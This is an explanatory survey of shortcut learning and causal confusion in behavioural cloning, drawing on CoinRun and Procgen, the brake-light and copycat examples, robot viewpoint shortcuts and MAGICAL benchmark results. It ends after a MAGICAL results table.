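# Shortcut learning and spurious cues in imitation learning from procedurally generated environments

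## Behavioural cloning, generated levels and the CoinRun game

Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of a demonstrator, which can be a person or another trained agent. One way this can fail is shortcut learning, in which the agent reproduces the demonstrator's actions but ties them to a feature of the scene that only accompanied the one the demonstrator was responding to. If a demonstrator in a video game always walks to a coin, and the coin is always on the right, then "walk to the coin" and "walk right" fit the recordings equally well, and the recordings alone don't determine which the agent will learn. Games with computer-generated levels are useful for studying this problem, and one of them, CoinRun, has a coin that is always on the right.

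### Learning by copying actions

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. Its training data are pairs (s, a), where s is an observation, such as one frame of a game, and a is the action that the demonstrator took at that moment. Training produces a policy, written π, which assigns a probability π(a|s) to every available action given the observation. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the policy as a classifier: the observation is the input and the action is the label, much as "cat" or "dog" is the label of a photograph. For N recorded pairs the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

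L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A pair adds more to the sum when the policy gave the recorded action a lower probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6. A policy that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over CoinRun's 15 actions has a loss of log 15, or about 2.7.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call this scheme ubiquitous in practice and note that language models are trained on the same loss, predicting the next piece of text instead of the next action. Minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which aims to find the policy, among those the network can represent, that makes the recorded actions most probable. Murphy writes the objective as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the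 demonstrator's policy and the clone's. The two objectives are equivalent because the divergence is the expected value of log π_demo(a|s) − log π(a|s) over the demonstrator's actions, and training the clone cannot change the first term.

Reinforcement learning instead trains an agent using a reward, a number it receives after each action. The agent adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of these rewards. This requires no demonstrator, whereas behavioural cloning relies on demonstrations and does not use the reward.

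Nothing in the cloning loss refers to coins, to winning or to dying, and the average runs only over observations that the demonstrator met. Murphy points to a difficulty that follows from the second fact. The clone's own actions determine what it sees next, so a small error can carry it into situations missing from the recordings, where it errs more. This is a different failure from shortcut learning, and Foster and colleagues proved that it is milder than earlier theory suggested. Take a deterministic demonstrator whose policy the network is able to represent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

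8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes. The length of an episode does not enter, except through R. But the guarantee covers only the environment that the recordings came from. A clone that relies on the coin's usual side can satisfy it in full and still fail once somebody moves the coin.

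### Levels, seeds and contexts

Procedural generation means creating game content with an algorithm instead of by hand. The program starts from a whole number, called the seed, which determines every random choice, such as the number of platforms, the positions of the obstacles and the background. The same seed therefore always produces the same level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They had 2³² possible seeds, about 4.3 billion. They gave one group of agents a new seed for every episode (one attempt at a level), and each of these agents trained on roughly two million different levels.

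A family of levels has a standard mathematical description. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state, a reward function R and a distribution ρ of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process is a collection of these, one for each value of a context c:

M(c) = (S, A, Tᶜ, Rᶜ, ρᶜ)

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) wrote *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with cases in mind such as a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. The context is hidden and does not change during an interaction. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) apply the same description to generated games in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The seed is the context c, the game is a family of Markov decision processes, and a level is the single process given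 by one value of c. An agent's expected score on the game is its expected score on a level, averaged over the distribution of seeds p(c).

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by behavioural cloning on games of this kind, using the loss above, also called cross-entropy. In their formulation, the context c sets the starting state and the transition function, while the reward function is the same in every level. The agent does not observe c, and its cloned policy chooses actions from the current frame alone.

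The notation helps distinguish two sorts of regularity. Some regularities hold for the seeds in the training set and few others. For example, among 200 levels, one background might happen to appear only where the first obstacle is a saw. Other regularities hold for every c that p(c) can produce, because the generator's code imposes them on every level. Sampling new seeds soon breaks the first sort but never the second.

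### CoinRun among the Procgen games

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms lie between them, and all are deadly. An episode ends when the player dies, collects the coin or runs out of time. The original version allowed 1,000 steps, and Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues say an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores, so an agent's average score divided by ten is the share of levels it completes.

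At each step the agent receives a colour image of 64×64 pixels and chooses one of 15 actions. The image centres on the player, so in a long level the coin can be out of view for much of the run. Until the coin appears, even a perfect demonstrator goes right because the coin is always further right in this game. In the current version, a single frame also doesn't show the player's speed, which matters for timing a jump. The original version showed the speed as two small squares in a corner of the image, and removing them made the game considerably harder.

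The current version of CoinRun belongs to Procgen, an open-source suite of 16 generated games released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020). All 16 games use the same image format and the same 15 actions, and each has an easy and a hard setting. By default, an agent needs little or no memory of earlier frames to play them. The generator also picks the graphics and backgrounds in every game.

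| Game | What the player must do | What the generator varies, besides graphics |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin at the far right | Platform sections, crates, obstacles |
| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | Timing and types of enemies and obstacles |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, obstacles, goal |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls, then reach a platform | Rooms, number and placing of enemies |
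| FruitBot | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | Barriers and gaps, objects, gates |
| Chaser | Collect every orb in a maze | Maze, large stars, enemies' starting places |
| Miner | Dig out the diamonds, then reach the exit | Boulders, diamonds, exit |
| Jumper | Find the carrot | Layout of the world, obstacles |
| Leaper | Cross roads and a river to the finish line | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
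| Maze | Find the cheese | Maze, from 3×3 to 25×25 cells |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish until larger than all others | Timing and position of fish |
| Heist | Collect keys, open locks, take the gem | Maze, locks, keys |
| Climber | Climb platforms and collect the stars | Platforms, enemies, stars |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships | Types, timing and position of ships, wooden obstacles |
| Ninja | Reach the mushroom at the end of the level | Platforms, bombs |
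| BossFight | Destroy a large enemy ship | Its health and attacks, number of rounds, meteors |

The generator usually places objects by sampling uniformly from all valid positions. The exceptions matter for shortcuts. CoinRun's coin and Ninja's mushroom are always at the end of the level, and the last platform in Climber always holds a star. Jumper has a different kind of regularity, an on-screen compass that shows the carrot's direction and distance, so an agent could follow the compass without ever recognising a carrot.

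Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues put the 16 games on a common scale using reference scores, which give a rough measure of how much an agent can gain from a constant of this sort. To set the bottom of each game's scale, they trained a policy with its observations masked out to find what score is trivially achievable. In CoinRun that score is 5 out of 10, so an agent that sees nothing gets the coin in about half the levels. Five other games also have a maximum of 10, and on the hard setting their figures are lower: 4 for Maze, 2 for Heist and Ninja, 1.5 for Leaper and 1 for Jumper. Some of CoinRun's 5 points may reflect levels with few obstacles, but a blind policy could hardly do so well if the coin were as likely to be to the left of the player as to the right.

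### Shortcuts and spurious cues

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their best-known example, a network that appears to recognise cows perfectly well can miss a cow on a beach, because it learned to detect the grass that most cows stood on in its training photographs.

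In imitation learning, a spurious cue is a feature that predicts the demonstrator's action in the training data but is not what the task depends on. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the right action. In the photographs, grass is the cue and "grass, therefore cow" is the shortcut. In CoinRun, the obvious candidates are the right-hand end of the level and the rule "keep going right", and agents trained by reinforcement learning have run past a coin that experimenters had moved. These labels involve some judgement. Going right is correct in every level that the ordinary generator produces, and it counts as a shortcut only because the designers meant the agent to pursue the coin. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule is the intended one lies "in the eye of the beholder".

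Geirhos and colleagues describe a toy experiment that resembles the CoinRun case because its cue is also a position. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept this arrangement but could only guess on pictures that broke it, so it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it from using position in that way.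 That design would not prevent the CoinRun shortcut, because a network of any design can learn to keep going right without reading the coin's position from the image.

Photographs contain correlations that come from the world and from the photographer's choices. A researcher who suspects that a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them has to find photographs of cows elsewhere, such as on beaches. In a procedurally generated environment, the code determines which features vary randomly between levels and which stay constant. An experimenter can find the constant features in the code, change one while leaving the rest of the generator alone, and produce as many levels as the test requires.

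Procgen as released does not offer this much control. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes Procgen's generation process as "both uncontrollable and unobservable", since the user can supply only a seed. No seed puts the coin on the left, so an experimenter who wants it there has to edit the game's source code. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone, because it limits how precise a question an experiment can answer. They recommend combining random generation with factors that the experimenter sets directly. The 2023 study used this approach to build 512 training levels for a different environment. The levels contained green moss tiles and orange lava tiles, and the specification made the position of moss correlate positively with distance from the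 goal and the position of lava correlate negatively.

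## Why cloning can settle on the wrong cue

Any feature that helps to predict the recorded action lowers the cloning loss, whether or not it had anything to do with the demonstrator's choice. Suppose a policy sees only one feature z of the observation. The lowest average loss it can reach is

H(a) − I(a; z)

where H(a) is the entropy of the recorded actions, meaning how unpredictable they are on their own, and I(a; z) is the mutual information, meaning how much of that unpredictability disappears once one knows z. Mutual information is symmetric. It has the same value if z causes a, if a causes z, or if something else causes both, so minimising the loss cannot by itself tell these cases apart.

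De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, measured how much information different inputs carried about a demonstrator's action in MountainCar, a standard control task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The demonstrator acted on two state variables, which carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The researchers then added the demonstrator's previous action to the clone's input. It carried 0.654 bits, although it had no influence on the demonstrator. A clone restricted to a single input would do better with the previous action than with one of the two real causes.

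### Levels, generators and demonstrators

In generated games, spurious cues can come from individual levels, from the generator or from the demonstrator.

A policy can identify a training level from details such as its background and memorise what the demonstrator did there, but this memorisation is useless in a level generated from a new seed.

The generator places the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so a clone that relies on that position will score well on held-out levels too.

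Demonstrators have habits that a clone can learn as cues. If a player holds down "right" for long stretches, the last action is a good predictor of the next one. If a player jumps at every crate, whether or not the jump is needed, crates predict jumping. A habit like this appears in all of that player's recordings, including those from held-out levels, so a clone that has learned it will predict the player's actions well there too. The fault becomes visible only when the clone plays for itself, and then only if the habit lowers its score.

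### A worked example with a moved coin

Suppose a demonstrator plays 200 CoinRun levels for 50 steps each, which gives 10,000 pairs of frame and action. The coin is always on the right, and, leaving jumps aside, the demonstrator moves towards it at every step. "Move right" and "move to the coin" then give the same action on all 10,000 pairs. If a policy assigns probability 0.9 to the action given by either rule, its loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, per step. Because the loss is the same for both rules, minimising it does not favour moving to the coin over moving right.

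Now somebody moves the coin in 4 of the 200 levels, so that in each of them the demonstrator walks left for 10 of the 50 steps. The rules disagree on 40 pairs. On those pairs the "move right" policy gives the recorded action a probability of only 0.1/14, about 0.007, which costs 4.94 nats instead of 0.105. Averaged over the whole data set, the wrong rule costs

(40 / 10,000) × (4.94 − 0.105) ≈ 0.019 nats per step

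more than the right one. It still agrees with the demonstrator on 99.6% of the pairs.

Training will push to reduce even a small difference in loss, but a policy can remove the difference without following the coin. It can memorise 40 frames, perhaps by the backgrounds of the four changed levels, then go left in those frames and right everywhere else. Its loss is again 0.105, but in a new level with the coin on the left, it walks right. This policy combines a regularity of the generator with details of single levels, and it behaves the same on the training data as a policy that has learned about coins.

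The penalty grows in proportion to the number of changed levels. With 100 changed levels, the rules would disagree on 1,000 pairs, the wrong rule's loss would be 0.48 nats higher per step, and the memorising policy would have to store 1,000 frames. At some point, following the coin becomes the easier solution for a network to find. That point depends on the network and on how training proceeds, so it cannot be found by arithmetic.

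### Many weights, one fit

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, express the same kind of tie in algebra. Their example is a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside the cup. Stack all the recorded inputs, the arm's state and its camera's view, into a matrix M, and the demonstrated actions into a matrix U. A linear policy is a matrix of weights W, and cloning looks for a W with MW = U. When the columns of M are independent, and the teacher makes no errors, the only solution is the teacher's own weights W*. When the bowl's position follows from the cup's, there are matrices V other than zero for which MV = 0. Then

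Ŵ = W* + V

fits every recording perfectly, and there are infinitely many such solutions. In new scenes where the bowl still stands beside the cup, the extra term V continues to cancel out and the robot makes no mistake. Once somebody moves the bowl, the term no longer cancels and the actions go wrong. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help.

There are infinitely many solutions only when one input is an exact linear function of others. Dai and colleagues say that any non-zero correlation between inputs is enough, which is too broad. If the bowl sometimes strays a little, there is a single best W, although it may be hard to estimate from a small, noisy set of recordings.

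An example with two inputs shows how much the choice of cue can matter. The arm reaches along a counter to the cup, and in training the bowl always sits in the same place beside the cup. The two positions, each measured from its own average, are therefore always equal, and any weighted sum of them gives the right reach if the weights add up to 1. The weights (1, 0) follow the cup and (0, 1) follow the bowl, while (3, −2) makes little sense but fits just as well. If the bowl is moved 10 cm from its usual place beside the cup, these policies miss by 0, 10 and 20 cm.

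These solutions all have the same loss, so the training procedure determines which one is learned. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. It starts from zero here and ends at the solution with the smallest weights, (½, ½), and the arm misses by 5 cm. If the bowl's position enters on a scale three times as large as the cup's, the same procedure ends at weights of 0.1 for the cup and 0.3 for the bowl. The arm then follows the bowl for 9 of the 10 cm.

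*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that linear models in general have this tendency. At the start of training, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the covariance between the weight's input and the action. Stretching an input's range by some factor therefore multiplies the gradient by the same factor, so the inputs that vary most come to dominate. Deep networks are not linear, so this result can only suggest what happens in CoinRun. It suggests that the coin is at a disadvantage as a cue, because it fills a small part of the frame when it is visible at all, and a network can raise its probability of going right without using the image.

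Dai and colleagues tested several existing methods on the coffee-making task and found that a robot could learn to attend to the bowl and then fail to make coffee when the bowl was gone. They then let teachers mark the objects that mattered, which provides information that recordings of actions lack.

### The brake light

The bowl has nothing to do with the arm's movements, but in many tasks the demonstrator's actions change what it sees next, and those changes predict its later actions. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about driving. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Without the light in its input, the second network learns to brake for pedestrians. The first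 learns to brake when the light is on. Its training loss is low, but it drives badly because the light stays off until the car brakes.

The light predicts braking so well because a driver's foot stays on the pedal throughout a stop. In every frame of a stop except the first, the light is on and the driver is still braking. Only the first frame, with a pedestrian in view and the light still off, distinguishes the two explanations. If stops last 50 frames, only one braking frame in 50 does so, and the same arithmetic applies as in the moved coin example.

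De Haan and colleagues call an imitator's reliance on such a feature causal misidentification, or causal confusion. They explain it by distinguishing P(a | x), the distribution of the driver's action in frames where x happens to hold, from P(a | do(x)), the distribution when someone brings x about by hand. In the recordings, a lit brake light goes with braking, but switching the light on by hand would not affect the driver. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts the driver's response to every such intervention must have correctly identified which inputs influence the driver.

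Passive recordings may not contain enough information to identify the real causes of an action. A common class of algorithms for finding causes tests whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits under this test and the spurious one carried 0.027, so an algorithm of this kind would classify none of the three as a cause. The test fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its present state, which therefore adds no information.

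To test whether clones rely on such cues, the researchers added a cue to each of five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were agents trained by reinforcement learning. One group of clones received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in the input or, in the Atari games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other group received random noise instead of the number, or unaltered screens in the Atari games. Both groups used the same networks and demonstrations, and the clones reached a loss near zero on held-out recordings.

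When the clones had to act, those that were not shown the previous action earned rewards that rose towards the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were shown it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the clones that saw the symbol had lower loss on held-out recordings but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues planted the cue themselves, so these experiments show what cloning does with it, but not how often such cues occur naturally. For evidence on that question, they turned to Wang and colleagues' results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where two networks learned to drive from overhead images. One of the networks also received a record of the car's past positions.

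| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history of positions predicted the demonstrator better but drove worse on every measure. Collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without), so the distances and interventions are stronger evidence. The history also contains useful information, and it is unclear from this comparison which part of it made the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues propose to find out through causal intervention, testing candidate sets of causes by querying the demonstrator or acting in the environment.

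### Copying the last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trace many cases of causal confusion to one cue, the demonstrator's previous action. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step after that. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets every step right except the one at which the driver switches. Its loss is low on both training and held-out data, but a car that followed it would never leave the light.

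They expect this copycat problem when the demonstrator's consecutive actions are similar and the clone can infer the previous action from its input. Two successive camera frames are often enough to infer it, because the change between them reflects what the driver just did. Designers usually add past frames to provide information that a single image lacks, such as speed, but these frames also give the clone the copycat cue.

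Wen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in six simulated robots. They hid the velocities, gave each clone the current and previous observations, and then tried to predict its next action from its last nine actions alone. If a clone repeats its own past actions, it should be easier to predict this way than the demonstrator, and the clones were easier to predict on all six robots. For Hopper, the squared error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator, and for a simulated humanoid it was 0.018 against 0.693. Across the tasks, the more predictable a clone was relative to its demonstrator, the smaller the share of the demonstrator's reward it earned. A walking robot kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it and fell over, and some clones of a running robot called HalfCheetah never started to move.

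| Robot | Demonstrator's reward | Clone with one observation | Clone with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,348 | 1,300 | 1,750 |
| Hopper | 1,780 | 275 | 293 |
| Humanoid | 4,963 | 587 | 565 |
| Reacher | −10 | −79 | −64 |
| Walker2d | 2,428 | 363 | 592 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,336 | −38 | 820 |

The second observation raised the average reward on five of the six robots, since it also revealed how fast the robot was moving, so more information does not always make a clone worse. But the copycat cue appears to have kept the clones from improving as much as they might have. As further evidence, when Wen and colleagues retrained the Hopper clone so that it could make less use of the previous action, its error in predicting the demonstrator's actions rose about tenfold, yet its reward rose from 293 to 683.

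How far this applies to Procgen depends on the clone's input. The clones that Mediratta and colleagues trained choose each action from a single frame, which largely removes the second condition. The original CoinRun, however, showed the player's speed in two squares that partly recorded recent actions, so the squares could have worked much like the brake light. The current version lacks them, and any history of frames that a researcher adds to replace them could have the same effect.

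### Causal confusion or covariate shift

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that these failures occur but reject the causal diagnosis. They blame covariate shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. In imitation learning, the clone's own actions cause this shift. Suppose a clone has learned that a braking car usually keeps braking. If it brakes once by mistake, its next input becomes "braking", which leads it to brake again, and the car stays where it is.

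Spencer and colleagues object that the previous state and action would confound the link between the present state s and the action a only if P(a | do(s)) differed from P(a | s). They found no such confounder in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, where the learner can observe every relevant variable. Under these conditions, cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy if the data are unlimited and cover every state, and if the network can represent the policy. So if a clone fails, it had too little data or an unsuitable network. The remaining errors then concentrate where the convenient feature is misleading, and feedback enlarges them.

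This leads them to sort imitation problems by difficulty. Let ε be the clone's error rate per step on the demonstrator's states and T the length of an episode. If the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, enough data drives ε to zero and plain cloning works. Otherwise some error is unavoidable, and its effect depends on how well the demonstrator's states cover those the clone visits. If the clone visits no state more than C times as often as the demonstrator did, its performance falls short of the demonstrator's by at most T·C·u·ε, where u bounds the harm from a single wrong action. If the clone can reach states that the demonstrator never visited, the bound is T²ε, which guarantees very little for a long episode.

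To support the claim that many benchmarks belong to the easy group, they cloned demonstrators on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded episodes for each. The clones matched the demonstrator's score of 500 on CartPole, and scored −107.8 against its −99.6 on MountainCar, 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper and 4,605 against 4,487 on HalfCheetah. The largest shortfall was on Ant, with 3,353 against 4,186, and scores varied widely. They also report reasonable results from repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiments with stronger optimisation and other kinds of network. If so, the original failure was partly due to how the clones were built and trained.

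How much of this applies to shortcuts in generated levels depends on whether the data cover every state. The brake-light example meets this condition because recordings of driving include frames in which the driver starts to brake while the light is still off. More recordings supply more of these frames, and some of de Haan and colleagues' clones did catch up with more demonstrations. In CoinRun, the ordinary generator never puts the coin on the left, so "go right" and "go to the coin" fit the recordings equally well, whether there are 200 levels or a million. This failure doesn't require a hidden confounder, because the recordings don't determine which rule is correct. It doesn't require feedback either, because a clone that has learned to go right will go the wrong way from its first step in a level with the coin on the left.

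Hidden variables make matters worse, as Spencer and colleagues concede: if something unobserved influences both the state and the demonstrator's action, cloning can fail even with infinite data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two forms of this. Their example is a company that wants to learn airline pricing from past prices. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Actual prices also move with operating costs, which the experts did not know when they set their margins. Given the recorded history h, cloning converges on

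E[a | h] = π(h) + E[ε | h]

where π(h) is the best available estimate of the experts' intended action and ε is the effect of the unknown costs. The last term is not zero, because past costs left their mark on the history. More data only estimates the wrong quantity more precisely.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built mazes where cloning can settle on the wrong cue. A simulated four-legged robot walks to a goal. The demonstrator senses which way its body faces, but the clone has only a compass, whose reading also depends on an unrecorded wind. During training, compass readings correlate with the demonstrator's turns. When the wind later changes, a robot that relies on this correlation walks into walls. Imitation methods that used every available input almost always failed.

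Whether a generated game has this problem depends on whether the demonstrator has information the clone lacks. In the current CoinRun, a single frame does not show the player's speed, so a person who remembers the last few seconds has information that a clone seeing only one frame does not. A trained agent that sees the same single frame as the clone has no extra information.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Shao and colleagues treat the settings of de Haan, Wen and Spencer as special cases of their own, arguing that any spurious correlation can be represented as a hidden variable that affects both earlier states and the present action. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that the hazard is real under either name. They note that asking the demonstrator for advice while the clone is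 acting is a general but demanding remedy, and that each known instance has otherwise needed its own fix so far.

Guo and colleagues also argue that some shortcuts are exact solutions of the imitation problem, so that no amount of data removes them. Their case is a robot with a large, fixed base model and a small added network, the residual head, which learns to correct it. When the base model proposes an action b, a human operator may take over and perform h instead. The head trains on the difference h − b. If the head receives b among its inputs, its error can be rearranged as

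Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

where Δ is the head's output. The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary clone that predicts the operator's whole action. The two training problems are therefore identical. The head can cancel b, which costs it nothing, and then has to learn the entire task from a handful of takeovers, in exactly the situations that had defeated the much larger base model. Guo and colleagues solve this by withholding b from the head.

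The theorem is correct, but it applies only to this design, not to cloning in general. Even in this design, more data from takeovers would help. It would not change the equivalence, but it would improve the clone that the head turns into, and with enough takeovers the robot would act correctly. The moved coin is a clearer example of an exact solution, because "go right" attains the lowest possible loss on the ordinary generator even as the number of levels grows without limit, though it is still the wrong rule.

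### Camera angles and robot instructions

Among the instances that Guo and colleagues list are robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Xing and colleagues studied this failure in large collections of robot demonstrations, and their analysis gives a condition for when a data set invites a shortcut. They divide everything in an observation into factors u that matter for the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and factors v that do not, such as the viewpoint and the background. A shortcut becomes available when the two are dependent in the training data:

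p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

The viewpoint then carries information about the task, and therefore about the action. This dependence makes the shortcut possible but not certain, since a network may still learn from u.

The way people assemble robot data sets tends to produce this dependence. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has over a million episodes and combines many sub-datasets from different laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 distinct task instructions in 27 of these sub-datasets, and only 165 occurred in more than one. Even if u and v are independent within a sub-dataset, they are dependent across the collection, because the background identifies the laboratory and the laboratory narrows down the task. Consistent with this, when three policies trained on the collection were told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel,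 a task from one sub-dataset, they went to pick up a can of coke, a task from another.

To measure the dependence, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for independent factors to 1 for factors that determine each other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v, it equals

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of u and v within each sub-dataset. If each sub-dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, D is 0 and the dependence is complete. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, D is 8 and the value falls to one third. Diversity inside the sub-datasets weakens the cue, but as long as they share nothing, it never removes it.

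Overlap between sub-datasets can remove it. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound that falls to zero as the shared values come to make up all of the data:

(4 − S) / (D + 4 − S)

S adds up the share of the data that falls on common values, for both factors and both sub-datasets, and lies between 0 and 4. The bound needs an unstated condition, that the shared values are equally frequent in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera and both handle cups and bowls. One uses the left camera in 99% of its episodes and handles cups in 99%, while for the other both figures are 1%. They share every value, so S is 4 and the bound is zero, yet in the combined data the object can still be predicted from the camera 98% of the time. A few episodes with the unusual combination don't make the factors independent, just as moving the coin in 4 of 200 levels did not.

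The controlled experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. The bowl's starting position and the matching instruction were relevant to the task, and the camera's viewpoint was not. Each half of the training data paired a different range of viewpoints with a different set of bowl positions. Xing and colleagues swapped these pairings in the test and measured how often the robot succeeded. Human viewers also gave each trial a score of 1 if the robot clearly went for the task paired with the viewpoint in training, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear or it aimed midway between the two.

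They tested three policies: Diffusion Policy (which has no language input), MiniVLA (a smaller vision-and-language model), and π0 (already trained on large robot data sets). With little diversity in each half and a large distance between the halves, the policies relied entirely on the viewpoint and never succeeded. Widening the range of viewpoints within each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance in all three. More bowl positions per half also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because images alone didn't show it clearly enough which object mattered. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the task. A low success rate on altered scenes therefore doesn't prove that a policy still relies on the shortcut, so human viewers had to score that reliance separately.

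Xing and colleagues ran a test with the same structure on a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting one kind of bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 with another kind of bag, all from the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then tested each instruction with the camera view that had been paired with the other bag, running ten trials per condition.

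| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The policy learned from the third object that the viewpoint did not determine the task, even though the new recordings never showed either of the original bags from the opposite camera. In a related test, a banana and a watermelon each appeared in the data with their own camera and background. Swapping the pictures of the fruits between scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The exact values are uncertain with so few trials, but the differences are large.

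Added variety can also make the problem worse. In the simulated task, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. Each viewpoint now identified a single task instead of narrowing the choice to five, and MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The same could happen in a generated game if the generator drew many backgrounds but assigned each one to a particular layout. More backgrounds would then make the layout easier to recognise, and the clone would have less need to use the objects in it.

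## Position and layout cues found in cloned agents

Moving the objects in a scene directly tests whether a cloned agent has tied its actions to their usual positions. Two imitation learning benchmarks, MAGICAL and Labyrinth, do this in small simulated worlds. In MAGICAL, every demonstration of a task starts from the same arrangement of objects. In Labyrinth, agents train on many different mazes, but the goal can be kept in the same corner of each one.

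### One starting arrangement

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a flat, simulated square workspace where a small robot with a gripper can push coloured blocks and drive over coloured rectangles called goal regions. For each of the eight tasks, the researchers used a keyboard to record 25 demonstrations themselves, all from one fixed starting arrangement, and each clone learned from 10 of them. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

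Toyer and colleagues then tested the clones on variants of each task, most of which change one aspect of it. The jitter variant shifts the robot and every object by up to 5% of the possible range. The layout variant places and turns them at random and changes the sizes of the goal regions. The colour variant reassigns colours, the shape variant reassigns shapes, and others change the number of blocks, or the friction and motor strength. The researchers trained five clones per task and ran each 100 times on every variant. On average, the clones scored 0.64 on the original arrangement, 0.56 on jitter, 0.52 on shape, 0.39 on colour and 0.14 on layout.

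| Task | What the robot must do | Original | Jitter | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push a block to the opposite corner | 0.98 | 0.86 | – |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the region's colour into it | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| MakeLine | Arrange the blocks in a line | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
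| FixColour | Push out the one block that doesn't match its region | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| ClusterColour | Group the blocks by colour | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
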